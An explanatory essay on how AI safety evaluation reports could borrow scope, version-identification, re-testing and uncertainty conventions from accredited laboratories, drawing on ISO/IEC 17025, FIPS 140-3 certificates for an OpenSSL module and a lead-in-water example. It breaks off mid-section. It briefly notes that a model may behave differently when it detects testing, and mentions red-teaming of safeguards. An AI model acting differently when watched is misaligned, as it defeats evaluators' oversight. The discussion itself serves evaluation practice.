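# What AI evaluation reports can learn from how accredited laboratories declare scope and uncertainty

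## How accredited laboratories report, and how AI evaluators report now

Laboratory accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to carry out named tests. It does not certify the products the laboratory tests. Laboratories that test drinking water, food, safety equipment or encryption hardware are commonly accredited. Accredited laboratories must state in their test reports which object they tested, the method they used, the test conditions and, in many cases, how uncertain the result is.

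Developers, government institutes and independent firms test AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and companies and regulators use the published results to judge whether a model is safe to release. AI evaluation is a younger field than laboratory testing, and no single set of rules governs its reports. Readers can easily come away thinking that the testers covered a behaviour, a language or a kind of use that they never tried, a mismatch called a coverage gap. Accredited laboratories have long experience of stopping customers from reading too much into a result. Some of their conventions may carry over to AI, but some probably won't, because an AI model, unlike a water sample, can behave differently when it is being tested.

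### From the standard to the laboratory

Accredited laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), requires every laboratory, whatever its size or field, to have impartial management, competent staff, suitable equipment, methods it has checked, and proper records and reports. It does not describe specific tests.

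An accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory meets those requirements. Britain and Australia each have one national body, while the United States has several, including a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now also writes guidance on AI evaluation. If the assessors are satisfied, the body publishes a scope of accreditation, which lists the tests, items and methods that the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited only to test for lead in drinking water cannot claim accreditation for lead in paint. ISO/IEC illustrate the point with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate the procedure for human serum, which means showing that it is adequate for that use too, but this takes more than the evidence from water.

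Between assessments, the laboratory has to keep checking its own work. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from the European directorate for the quality of medicines, explains that staff must record their quality checks so that trends can be detected. Many laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several of them test the same item and compare results.

Accreditation bodies mostly check one another, and those that pass agree to accept one another's accreditations. For laboratories, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this arrangement for many years, and older documents still refer to it. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over on January 1, 2026 from ILAC and from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which did the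 equivalent job for other kinds of accreditation. NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) describes the change as a merger, and IAF (2026) promises a single recognition arrangement covering everything the two older ones did. UKAS, the British accreditation body, tells laboratories to keep using the old marks until the new one is available, so ILAC's name will still appear on documents for a while.

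A buyer who receives a test report from abroad can trace it to the laboratory that did the test, the national body that assessed the laboratory, and the other national bodies that assessed that body. This gives the buyer someone to complain to, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is right.

### What goes into a laboratory report

Clause 7.8 of the standard governs reports. Suppose a manufacturer sends a laboratory one bicycle helmet and asks for the drop test described in a published helmet standard. The test measures the peak deceleration of a dummy head inside the helmet, and the limit is, say, 250 g.

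The report begins with identification. NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk*, a one-page guide to the reporting clauses, lists the core entries, including the laboratory's name and address, a unique document number, the customer, the method, and an unambiguous description of the item, with its condition where that matters. For the helmet, the description includes the maker, model, size and serial number, and mentions a cracked shell if it arrived with one. The laboratory also gives the dates on which it received the helmet, tested it and issued the report, and names the person who authorised the release.

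The report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested. Dropping one helmet reveals very little about the manufacturer's production control, which determines whether the other 20,000 helmets from the same factory would perform as well. If the manufacturer chose the helmet, the laboratory states that its results apply to the sample as received. NIST also recommends a statement forbidding anyone to reproduce only part of the report without the laboratory's approval, which makes it harder to circulate just the favorable page.

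The report must also state any additions to the method, deviations from it and exclusions. If the helmet standard calls for drops at room temperature, −20 °C and 50 °C, and the cold chamber was out of order, the laboratory has to report that it didn't do the −20 °C drops. This requirement is a large part of how clause 7.8 exposes coverage gaps, and it works only because the method is published, so a reader can compare the report with it and see which drops are missing. The clause doesn't impose a general duty to list everything the laboratory left untested, so a helmet report needn't mention that the strap wasn't checked for allergens.

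The laboratory is responsible for all the information in its report except what the customer provides, such as a manufacturer's statement that the helmet came off the normal production line. The laboratory must mark such information as the customer's and add a disclaimer where it could affect the validity of the results.

The standard requires every calibration certificate, which records how an instrument compares with a reference, to state the measurement uncertainty. A test report must state it only when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it could change whether the result is a pass or a fail. A laboratory that declares a pass or fail must apply a documented decision rule that specifies how it accounts for uncertainty.

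An accredited laboratory must separate opinions from results. A peak of 210 g is a result, while "This design should protect children in low-speed falls" is an opinion. Only authorised staff may give opinions, and they must document the basis for each one and label it as an opinion. If the laboratory later finds a mistake in a report, it must issue an amendment that identifies the change and refers to the original.

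A laboratory may omit core entries if it has valid reasons, and it can agree with the customer on a simplified report, so long as it keeps the missing information readily available. A short report is therefore not proof of poor practice, although someone other than the customer who finds it online may have trouble getting the omitted information.

### What AI evaluators test

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, or tends to. Most current evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The simplest form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which yields a figure such as 83% correct. In red-teaming, testers try to get around the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. An agent task gives the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to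 run code, and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI system's help with people who have, for example, only an internet search. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which can differ a good deal from what it is able to do.

Developers collect many such results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. It typically mixes measurements, descriptions of safeguards and the company's own judgement of the risk.

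Models are difficult to test, partly because a score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. The term "test item" can cause confusion too, because AI evaluators often use it for a single benchmark question, while laboratories use it for the object being tested. In AI, that object would be the model itself, in a particular version and with particular settings.

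### What current guidance asks evaluators to report

NIST's AI centre released a draft guide to voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and asked for comments by March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). No final version seems to have followed; international guidance from July still links to the January draft. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, for instance with confidence intervals, and not to stretch a benchmark result beyond its intended scope. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft encourages evaluators to consider publishing results question by question, and that it treats the release of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers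 had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produced different outcomes, which a chemist would recognise as a repeatability problem. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability.

The July guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced it as the network's first best-practice document. Parts of it are close to a laboratory manual. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the exact version of the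 test code and all the settings, and say whether safeguards were on or off. They should also name the provider that ran the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and take the reported score from another. If a model remarks that it is in a test, they should report that too, though a model can be aware of a test without saying so.

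The network also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and to acknowledge which aspects of it they leave out. On paper this goes further than clause 7.8, which has no such general duty. The trouble is the range of tests the document covers. The International Network confined it to automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and put red-teaming, agent tasks, propensity evaluations and uplift studies out of scope, along with the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also suit agent tasks, as its members point out. Still, the most detailed advice is for the kind of test that is easiest to standardise, and a claim that a model is safe usually leans on the others as well. NIST has started on one of them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, opened a draft for comment until February 22. ("SI" stands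 for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI, and its centre's abbreviation has grown from CAISI to CAISSI.)

Canada's institute looked beyond automated tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators state the purpose of the test and the context of use, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Its example of uncertainty is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

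ISED also addresses a problem that a helmet laboratory hardly faces, since anyone may read the helmet method. An AI evaluator may have to hide part of the method because the questions contain dangerous knowledge, because others could copy a successful attack on a model's safeguards, or because developers might train future models on published questions. ISED proposes giving different readers different levels of detail, and telling the public at least how the evaluators built and validated a secret dataset. That is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison between report and method that laboratories rely on.

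The European Union's guidance comes closest to law, because developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should not be an accident of the set-up, it should hold outside the test, and others should be able to obtain it again. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, covers the evaluations in developers' model reports and began with tests of chemical and biological risk.

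Laboratories must mark information that came from the customer, label opinions as opinions, and issue traceable amendments. Neither the network's document nor the Canadian list has equivalent rules for AI evaluators. The first omission may matter most, because an outside tester often has only the developer's word that the model it tested is the one the public will get. A laboratory would have to flag that as the customer's statement. ISED wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas ISO/IEC let a company's own laboratory test its products but require it to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one.

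### What evaluators publish in practice

The largest check of actual reporting appeared in June 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, first worked out what a good report should contain. They screened 748 papers, kept 52, extracted 730 recommendations from them and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Then they built software that gathers public results from leaderboards, testing frameworks and volunteers, works out when different names refer to the same model, and records which pieces of information are missing. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (STREAM appears in their survey of fifteen earlier formats and tools, as a partial reporting framework with no common format for the records of test runs.)

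Of the 50,461 entries, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one field needed to reproduce the result. An entry for an ordinary benchmark needed only two settings to count as complete: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and maximum length from 95.6%. Agent benchmarks had extra fields, and two of these, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, were always missing.

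Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looked just as thin, with a median completeness of 10.7%, or the equivalent of three of the 28 fields. This figure may understate what was documented, because the software takes most of its descriptive information from existing benchmark cards and found a matching card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, many fields would have stayed empty even if the benchmark's original paper contained the answer. The comparison between developers and outsiders has a similar limitation. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic reproduction settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. But a developer who printed the temperature deep inside a system card could still score zero. Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would show up on any platform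 that used the same sources. That is a fair point, but it makes the audit better evidence of what a reader can readily find than of what evaluators wrote down.

The third headline figure, that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, is less exposed to this problem. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of this disagreement will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error and ISED's 100-question example has an interval 15 points wide. Some will come from different settings, which are hard to trace because of the missing fields. Laboratories organise proficiency tests to separate these causes. Safety benchmarks did comparatively well on independence. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks.

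Reuel and colleagues chose not to enforce reporting because they expect evaluators to ignore another compulsory form. Their cards show omissions without grades or a pass mark. An accredited laboratory, by contrast, would have to explain to its assessors why it kept leaving the method out of its reports.

Filling in all 28 fields would not close every coverage gap. An evaluator could publish the temperature, the output limit and the full scoring rule, and a reader might still assume that the test covered Swahili, an attacker with a month to work, or the model with its safeguards removed. A reader of the helmet report could discover that the cold drop was missing by comparing the report with a published method, but AI evaluators rarely have an agreed method, and the model they test can differ between providers. Which coverage gaps would laboratory rules have required evaluators to disclose,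 and which would have remained in a report that met every clause?

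## A cryptographic module: what the laboratory may test and what the certificate covers

Of the products that accredited laboratories test, encryption software is probably the most like an AI model. It is digital, anyone can copy it perfectly, and its makers keep changing it. When a maker releases a new version, customers go on relying on the laboratory's report about the old one. The joint encryption-testing programme that the United States and Canada announced in 1995 has had three decades to deal with this problem, which AI evaluators met only recently.

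A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, creates keys and checks digital signatures. It can be a chip, a whole device or a single software library. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for modules in 11 areas, at four levels of security. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a vendor takes its module to an accredited laboratory of its choice, which tests it, reviews the documentation and source code, and writes a report. A laboratory cannot test a module if it designed or coded any part of it or has a stake in it. A joint US and Canadian office, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), reviews the report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The module is then called "validated".

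NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page the agency keeps up to date, reports more than 1,000 active modules. Federal agencies that need to encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, because the government treats data encrypted by anything else as unencrypted.

### The laboratory's scope

NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits these laboratories. NVLAP's *AEGISOLVE, Inc* (2009) is an actual scope, for a laboratory in Paso Robles, California. It dates from the time of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but the form is easy to follow. These are its opening entries:

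| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Field | Cryptographic and Security Testing |
| Valid | January 1 to December 31, 2009 |
| 17BCS | Basic Cryptographic and Security Testing |
| 17CAV | Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Testing |
| 17CAV/01 | NIST's algorithm validation system, for all the security functions approved under FIPS 140-2 |

Each code stands for a package of tests. Under 17CAV/01, the laboratory could check an algorithm by running it and comparing the output with known results. Testing a whole module also involves checking such things as who can operate it and how it erases old keys, so it required further codes, which built on one another. NVLAP's *CST LAP* required a laboratory that wanted the higher of two software-module scopes to hold the lower one as well as the algorithm and basic scopes. Applicants couldn't leave out any of the test methods within a code. The current code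 for modules is 17CM, and a laboratory still needs the algorithm scope first. At least two of its testers must pass an exam of about 100 questions before the assessors visit.

Scopes in other fields can be more detailed. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025), for an electronics laboratory in Illinois, runs to eight pages. It specifies editions of standards, including one from 1989, and lists which tests the laboratory may do in its annex next door.

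A laboratory may do work outside its scope, but NIST (2022) permits the NVLAP name and logo only on reports that describe only testing within the scope. On that wording, a report that includes even one test outside the scope cannot use the name or logo.

### Fixed and flexible scopes

The Californian scope is fixed, meaning it lists exactly what the laboratory may do. ILAC's *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010) lists the usual elements of a scope: the field, the type of test, the object or material, the property tested and the method. ILAC has since revised the guideline, but the basic idea is the same. A fixed scope is attractive because customers can see precisely what it covers, and assessors check the laboratory's competence each time the laboratory adds to it (European Accreditation, 2019).

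According to UKAS (2019), a laboratory with a fixed scope could apply to extend it at any time, but the assessment might take too long for the laboratory to respond promptly to the market, even when it had already shown competence in closely related work. For example, a food laboratory accredited to measure cadmium in jam had to apply again before it could offer the same measurement for bread.

A flexible scope lets the laboratory validate changes itself and start work without asking first. ILAC describes four kinds of change. The laboratory may test a new material, such as bread as well as jam, or test for a new substance, such as other trace metals as well as cadmium. It may also change the method's measuring range and uncertainty, or adopt an equivalent method. UKAS adds the example of a laboratory that tests how pipes withstand heat and pressure and is asked to test the fittings that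 join them.

A flexible scope doesn't cover a wholly new technique. ILAC excludes new measurement principles, and UKAS excludes any activity for which the laboratory hasn't already demonstrated the key components. This is because the accreditation body approves a method under a flexible scope before anyone has written it, which it can do only because assessors have watched the laboratory use the technique and checked how it validates changes. From years of good work with one instrument, assessors can infer very little about how the staff would handle a different one. For the same reason, UKAS may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and add flexibility once there are some examples to review.

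In return for this flexibility, the laboratory must keep an up-to-date list of its accredited activities, including new and modified ones, and make it available to UKAS and other interested parties. Reports must state clearly that a result falls within the flexible scope. Between visits, UKAS can ask for the records of any activity the laboratory has added. If the laboratory has extended its scope too far, UKAS can withdraw the flexibility or suspend the accreditation. The laboratory must also write to every customer directly affected to explain that earlier reports were outside its scope, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the paperwork.

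### One certificate, line by line

A scope covers the laboratory, so a buyer who wants to know about the product has to read its certificate. NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) covers the OpenSSL FIPS Provider, a module from the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library. The certificate dates from March 11, 2025, and expires on March 10, 2030. Its overall level is 1, the lowest. Physical security is marked as not applicable because a software library has no case to break open. The certificate lists the approved algorithms in more than 70 entries.

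The version number is in the security policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate. In the policy for the first validation, OpenSSL identifies the module as version 3.1.2 and names three files, one for Linux and Unix, one for Windows and one for Mac. The laboratory tested them on six combinations of operating system and computer, each with the processor's built-in encryption features on and off, for twelve environments in total. One combination is Windows 10 Pro on a Dell Inspiron 7591, and another is macOS 11.5.2 on a Mac Mini. The Inspiron is a consumer laptop, and most agencies presumably run their servers on other hardware.

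The certificate also has a two-part caveat. The first part limits the certificate to the module "when operated in approved mode". The policy defines this mode as a list of settings, and a program that calls a forbidden algorithm takes the module out of it. The second part reads: "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)." SSPs are sensitive security parameters. A strong key needs good random numbers, and this module gets its randomness from outside, through the program that uses it. The laboratory couldn't test every such program, so the certificate doesn't guarantee the strength of the keys.

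A buyer could easily overlook this coverage gap, since strong keys are much of the point of encryption. The CMVP disclosed it on the front page of the certificate, even though clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 17025 would not necessarily have led to its disclosure, because the laboratory didn't depart from its method.

### "Vendor affirmed"

If an agency wants to run the module on a server that isn't on the list, one option is for the vendor to have a laboratory test the extra environment and for the CMVP to add it to the certificate. wolfSSL (2025), another maker of encryption software, added 25 environments to its certificate this way, about ten months after receiving it.

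The cheaper option is for the vendor to affirm that the module works there, with no testing by an accredited laboratory. The vendor may do this for software at Level 1 if the source code is unchanged and the operating system is on the list or compatible with one that is. The module then keeps its validated status, but the CMVP makes no statement about whether it operates correctly in the new environment or how strong its keys are. The vendor has to put a disclaimer to that effect in the security policy. According to atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance*, vendor-affirmed platforms appear in the policy and not on the certificate. The first policy for certificate #4985 listed no vendor-affirmed platforms.

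### When the vendor patches the module

Any change to the module that does not go through the programme ends its validated status, even if the change makes the module safer.

Fully validating a module again after every patch would be unworkable, so the manual provides simpler procedures for smaller changes. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory confirms this and tests the parts of the module the change touched. If a change does affect security, the vendor can apply for an update as long as less than 30% has changed in each of several categories, such as algorithms, security services and self-tests. For example, altering two of ten services counts as a 20% change in that category. Otherwise, the module needs full validation as a new module.

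A vendor can also take a quick route when it fixes a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue and changes nothing else of substance. The laboratory confirms this, tests the affected requirements and runs regression tests to check that the fix hasn't broken something that used to work. The old version normally comes off the certificate because it has a known vulnerability, but the vendor can keep it on by showing that users can avoid the problem.

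The severe rule is bearable because the module's boundary is small, as OpenSSL illustrates. *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, as of August 2026, lists 57 OpenSSL vulnerabilities fixed since version 3.1.2. Only six affect a FIPS module, and one of those affects only the module in version 3.6. The rest mostly concern the larger library around the module, which the vendor can patch as often as it likes because OpenSSL designed the module to work unchanged with newer versions of the library.

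It doesn't help with flaws inside the boundary. One such flaw is a timing leak that might let an attacker learn something about a signing key. Version 3.1.8 contains the fix, but the original certificate covers 3.1.2. OpenSSL advises users of the affected module not to make the affected type of signature where an attacker could be running code in the same data centre, which a public cloud customer can hardly rule out. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2024, so within months of being issued, if not from the first day, the certificate covered a version with a known type of weakness.

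OpenSSL prepares fixed versions of the module and pursues updates to the certificate, but at its own discretion. Once public updates for a release line end, only its support customers get the fixes.

### What the programme costs

OpenSSL began the validation of version 3.1.2 in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). The next validation took less time. According to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026), OpenSSL 3.5, which added algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, came out in April 2025 and received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. The laboratory had finished by October 2025, when OpenSSL announced the submission (OpenSSL, 2025), so government review took about 13 of those months. After certification, a company that bought a product with OpenSSL built in still has to wait for the product's maker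 to adopt the new module.

Much of the delay is queuing. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module waited 250 days for its review to start, and the review and exchange of comments took another 91. The queue shrank from 244 entries on July 24, 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 196 four weeks later (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the total cost of a certificate at $200,000 or more, over 18 to 30 months. That is a consultancy's estimate, and the cost surely varies a lot between a small library and a complicated device.

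OpenSSL doesn't put every minor release through validation because the process takes too long, according to its *README-FIPS*. Lawlor (2025), who heads a testing laboratory, advises vendors to use standard designs where they can, since unusual ones cause delay. To speed up validation, the CMVP for a time offered interim certificates after a less rigorous review. atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* gives their lifetime as two years instead of five, which was at least a visible sign of the lighter review.

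An agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a fixed but unvalidated module that the government counts as no encryption. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a buyer can learn from a certificate which version and configuration were evaluated, but not whether the product is secure today.

### A scope entry for an AI evaluator

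The laboratory's scope is the easier of the two documents to adapt to AI. Here is a draft for an invented evaluator that tests whether models can break into computer networks. Laboratory scopes don't have the third column, but it is included here because AI evaluation has no agreed test methods, so readers would struggle to work out what is missing.

| Parameter | Within the scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
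| Hazard domain | Intrusion into company networks | Biological and chemical weapons, fraud, manipulation |
| Type of test | Agent tasks in simulated networks | Red-teaming of safeguards, uplift studies, propensity evaluations |
| Access level | Developer's interface, safeguards off, full transcripts | Access to the weights or internal activity of the model |
| Languages | English | All others |
| Length of task | Up to 40 hours for a skilled person | Longer campaigns |
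| Method | The evaluator's own procedure, by version number | Any other procedure |

If this evaluator published a finding about fraud, it would have to leave the accreditation mark off that report.

The scope gives only the outer limits, however. An evaluator accredited for tasks of up to 40 hours might have run nothing longer than two hours on a particular model, and only the test report would show that. An evaluator with a narrow scope may also have trouble finding customers, so evaluators would be under pressure to describe the hazard domain simply as "cybersecurity". ILAC's ingredients don't prevent that, so the assessors would have to insist on something narrower.

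A fixed scope would be out of date almost immediately, because evaluators have to write harder tasks as models improve. Some of the flexibility that laboratories have would also suit AI evaluation. Adding a simulated network to an evaluation resembles adding a pesticide to a soil test. But moving from reading a model's output to examining its internal activity is clearly a new technique, and the evaluator should have to apply to add it to its scope.

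Cases in between are harder. Suppose the evaluator wants to use the same simulated network for a propensity evaluation, to see whether a model breaks in when nobody has asked it to. The equipment and software are the same, but the conclusions would no longer be about capability. Chemists can often tell whether a technique is new by looking at the instrument. AI evaluators use much the same tools for everything, so an accreditation body would have to look at the type of conclusion, and by that standard the propensity evaluation is a new technique.

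Adding a language to an evaluator's scope may not be a routine extension. A food laboratory that moves from jam to bread can add a known amount of cadmium to a loaf and see whether its method detects it. An evaluator that moves from English to Swahili has no model with a known level of hacking ability in Swahili to check its test against. It could have fluent speakers check the translations and solve the tasks, which would be useful but weaker evidence that the test works.

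### What identifies a tested model

For the second document, the certificate, the first job is to pin down the test item. A product name won't do, because developers can change what lies behind it. The record would need at least the following:

- The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The evaluator can record a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does.
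- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before a user types anything. One added sentence can change which requests it refuses.
- The tools, with their permissions. A model that can only describe an attack is a different hazard from one that can carry it out.
- The safeguards, including any separate filters that check requests and answers, and the thresholds at which they step in.
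- The reasoning budget, which limits how much working the model can do before it answers. More working often means better results on hard tasks.

International guidance already asks for most of this, and also for the provider that ran the model, which corresponds to the tested environments on a cryptographic certificate. AI reports could borrow the certificate's caveat next to the result. If business customers can replace the system prompt with their own, the evaluator is in much the same position as the laboratory that couldn't vouch for random numbers supplied by others. The evaluator could write, "No assurance of behaviour under a customer's own system prompt."

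The cryptographic programme also expects users to check that the version they have is the validated one. Someone who installs OpenSSL can look up its version, but someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers and has neither the weights nor, usually, the system prompt. For these users to make the same check, the developer would have to publish an identifier for the whole configuration and change it whenever any part changed. It could keep the system prompt secret by publishing a hash instead of the text. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to keep the identifier up to date.

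### An update after the test

Suppose that on March 2 an evaluator makes 200 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and two succeed, a rate of 1%. On March 20 the developer doubles the reasoning budget and relaxes a filter after complaints that the model refuses harmless questions. The weights and the product's name stay the same, and the developer doesn't announce the changes. In April a hospital reads the evaluator's report and buys the service.

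The report is still correct, since it relates only to the item tested, but that item is no longer on sale. If the evaluator identified the model only by its name, the hospital has no reason to suspect a change. A record of the full configuration would help only if the hospital could find out which configuration it was getting. Under the cryptographic rule, the developer would have lost its certificate on March 20 and would have had to go back to a laboratory before claiming certification again.

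An AI model's test result can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because testers and attackers get better at elicitation. Similarly, when the CMVP stops accepting a cryptographic algorithm, it may move modules that use it to a historical list, although the modules haven't changed. It does the same when a certificate reaches its end date, as happened to the older OpenSSL module on NIST's *Certificate #4811*. An AI test result could have an end date too, though nobody has a good basis for choosing one, and five years would be far too long.

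### Can evaluators re-test only after material changes?

Developers could reply that they change something almost every week, that they can't pay for a full evaluation each time, and that most changes don't matter, so evaluators should re-test only when a change is material.

The cryptographic programme largely accepts that argument. But there the accredited laboratory judges the change, and the CMVP can overrule it. The laboratory can compare the source code of both versions, see which lines are different and work out which requirements they affect. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, because further training may shift a great many of them by tiny amounts, and nobody can reliably tell from those shifts which behaviours will change. The 30% threshold makes no sense here either, since a developer could alter every weight with little visible effect, or alter one sentence of the system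 prompt and get a noticeably different model. For new weights, the developer can find out whether a change is material only by testing the model, which is the expense it hoped to avoid.

A short check can easily miss the change. Suppose the updates of March 20 raised the true success rate of attacks from 1% to 7%, and the evaluator repeats only 30 of its 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.93 to the power of 30, or about 11%. A single success wouldn't be alarming either, since the original model would produce exactly one about 22% of the time. The chance of seeing no more than one after the update is 37%, so an evaluator who dismissed a single success would miss a sevenfold increase more than a third of the time. If the evaluator repeated all 200 attempts, the chance of seeing two or fewer successes after the update would be below one in 10,000.

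The developers' reply works better for the parts around the weights. For hardware, the CMVP publishes tables that specify in advance how much testing a change requires. If two devices differ only in hard drive capacity, the laboratory checks the paperwork and confirms that both exist. If they use two different kinds of flash memory, it runs a small selection of tests. If one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, it runs the complete regression set.

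AI evaluators could draw up a similar table. A new colour scheme for the website would require no tests. A move to different computers would require rerunning a fixed sample of tasks large enough to detect a stated difference. A new tool, a relaxed filter or a larger reasoning budget would require every test in the hazard domains it could affect, and new weights would require the full set of tests. The evaluator, not the developer, would have to decide which row a change belongs in. The table would be guesswork at first, because evaluators have far less experience than the CMVP of which changes cause trouble.

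Safety fixes would need their own quick route, so that a developer that finds a way past its safeguards doesn't leave the flaw unfixed for months to keep its certificate valid. If the developer adds a filter, an evaluator can confirm that the weights and everything else are unchanged, and test the filter. If it retrains the model instead, it can't show that it fixed the flaw and changed nothing else, so it would need the longer route.

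Until the evaluator has re-tested, the developer could still release the new version and label it "developer affirmed". The label would mean that an outside evaluator had tested a different version, that the developer believed the results still held, and that the evaluator made no claim about whether they did. Adding the label takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to agree on what counts as a material change. With it, the hospital would at least have known in April that it was relying on the developer's word.

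## Lead in drinking water: how an uncertainty is built up and stated

A cryptographic module passes or fails each test, so its certificate has no plus-or-minus figure. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water gets a number, and it would probably get a slightly different one if it analysed the same bottle again tomorrow. The customer needs to know how far off the reported number could reasonably be.

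Most laboratories calculate their uncertainty with a method from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually called the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, and metrology is the science of measurement.) When the International Bureau of Weights and Measures surveyed national laboratories in the late 1970s, nearly all that replied wanted an agreed procedure, but they had no consensus on what it should be. Under some older methods, laboratories deliberately overstated their uncertainties to be safe. JCGM asks for a realistic figure instead, partly because other people will use it in their own calculations. An exaggerated uncertainty can also lead a manufacturer to scrap good products, for example.

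*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains that error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. The laboratory can't know its error, because nobody knows the true value. Uncertainty is its estimate of how large that error might be.

### From the measurand to a list of sources

Suppose a laboratory measures 9.2 µg/L (micrograms per litre) of lead in a bottle of tap water. All figures in this example are illustrative.

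The GUM method starts with the measurand, the quantity the laboratory intends to measure. The more accurate the measurement needs to be, the more closely the laboratory must define the measurand. A laboratory measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre must specify the temperature, because steel expands as it warms, but it can leave the temperature out if it is measuring to the nearest millimetre. In the lead example, the measurand is the concentration of total lead, both dissolved and in particles, in the bottle the laboratory received.

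The laboratory then writes a measurement model, an equation that shows how the result depends on everything that goes into it. The general form is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where Y is the measurand and the Xs are the inputs. A simple model for the lead result would be:

c = r × K × D / R

Here c is the concentration and r is the instrument's reading. K allows for calibration error and D for day-to-day variation. R is the recovery, the fraction of the lead present that the method measures. The laboratory's best estimate of each of K, D and R is 1, so the result is the reading, 9.2. The equation includes the three factors because the laboratory can't be sure that any of them is exactly 1.

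The model helps the laboratory list its sources of uncertainty. JCGM's suggestions include an incomplete definition of the measurand, an unrepresentative sample, the instrument's limited resolution, inexact reference values and approximations in the method. Chemists can rarely put every source into an equation. Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026), a guide from a network of analytical chemists, gives the example of pesticide residues in tomatoes, where ripeness can affect the result in ways that are hard to model. The guide therefore lets laboratories estimate the combined effect of many sources from the data they already collect when they check a method.

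### Type A and Type B

The laboratory has to express the uncertainty from each source as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty, u. It can do this in two ways.

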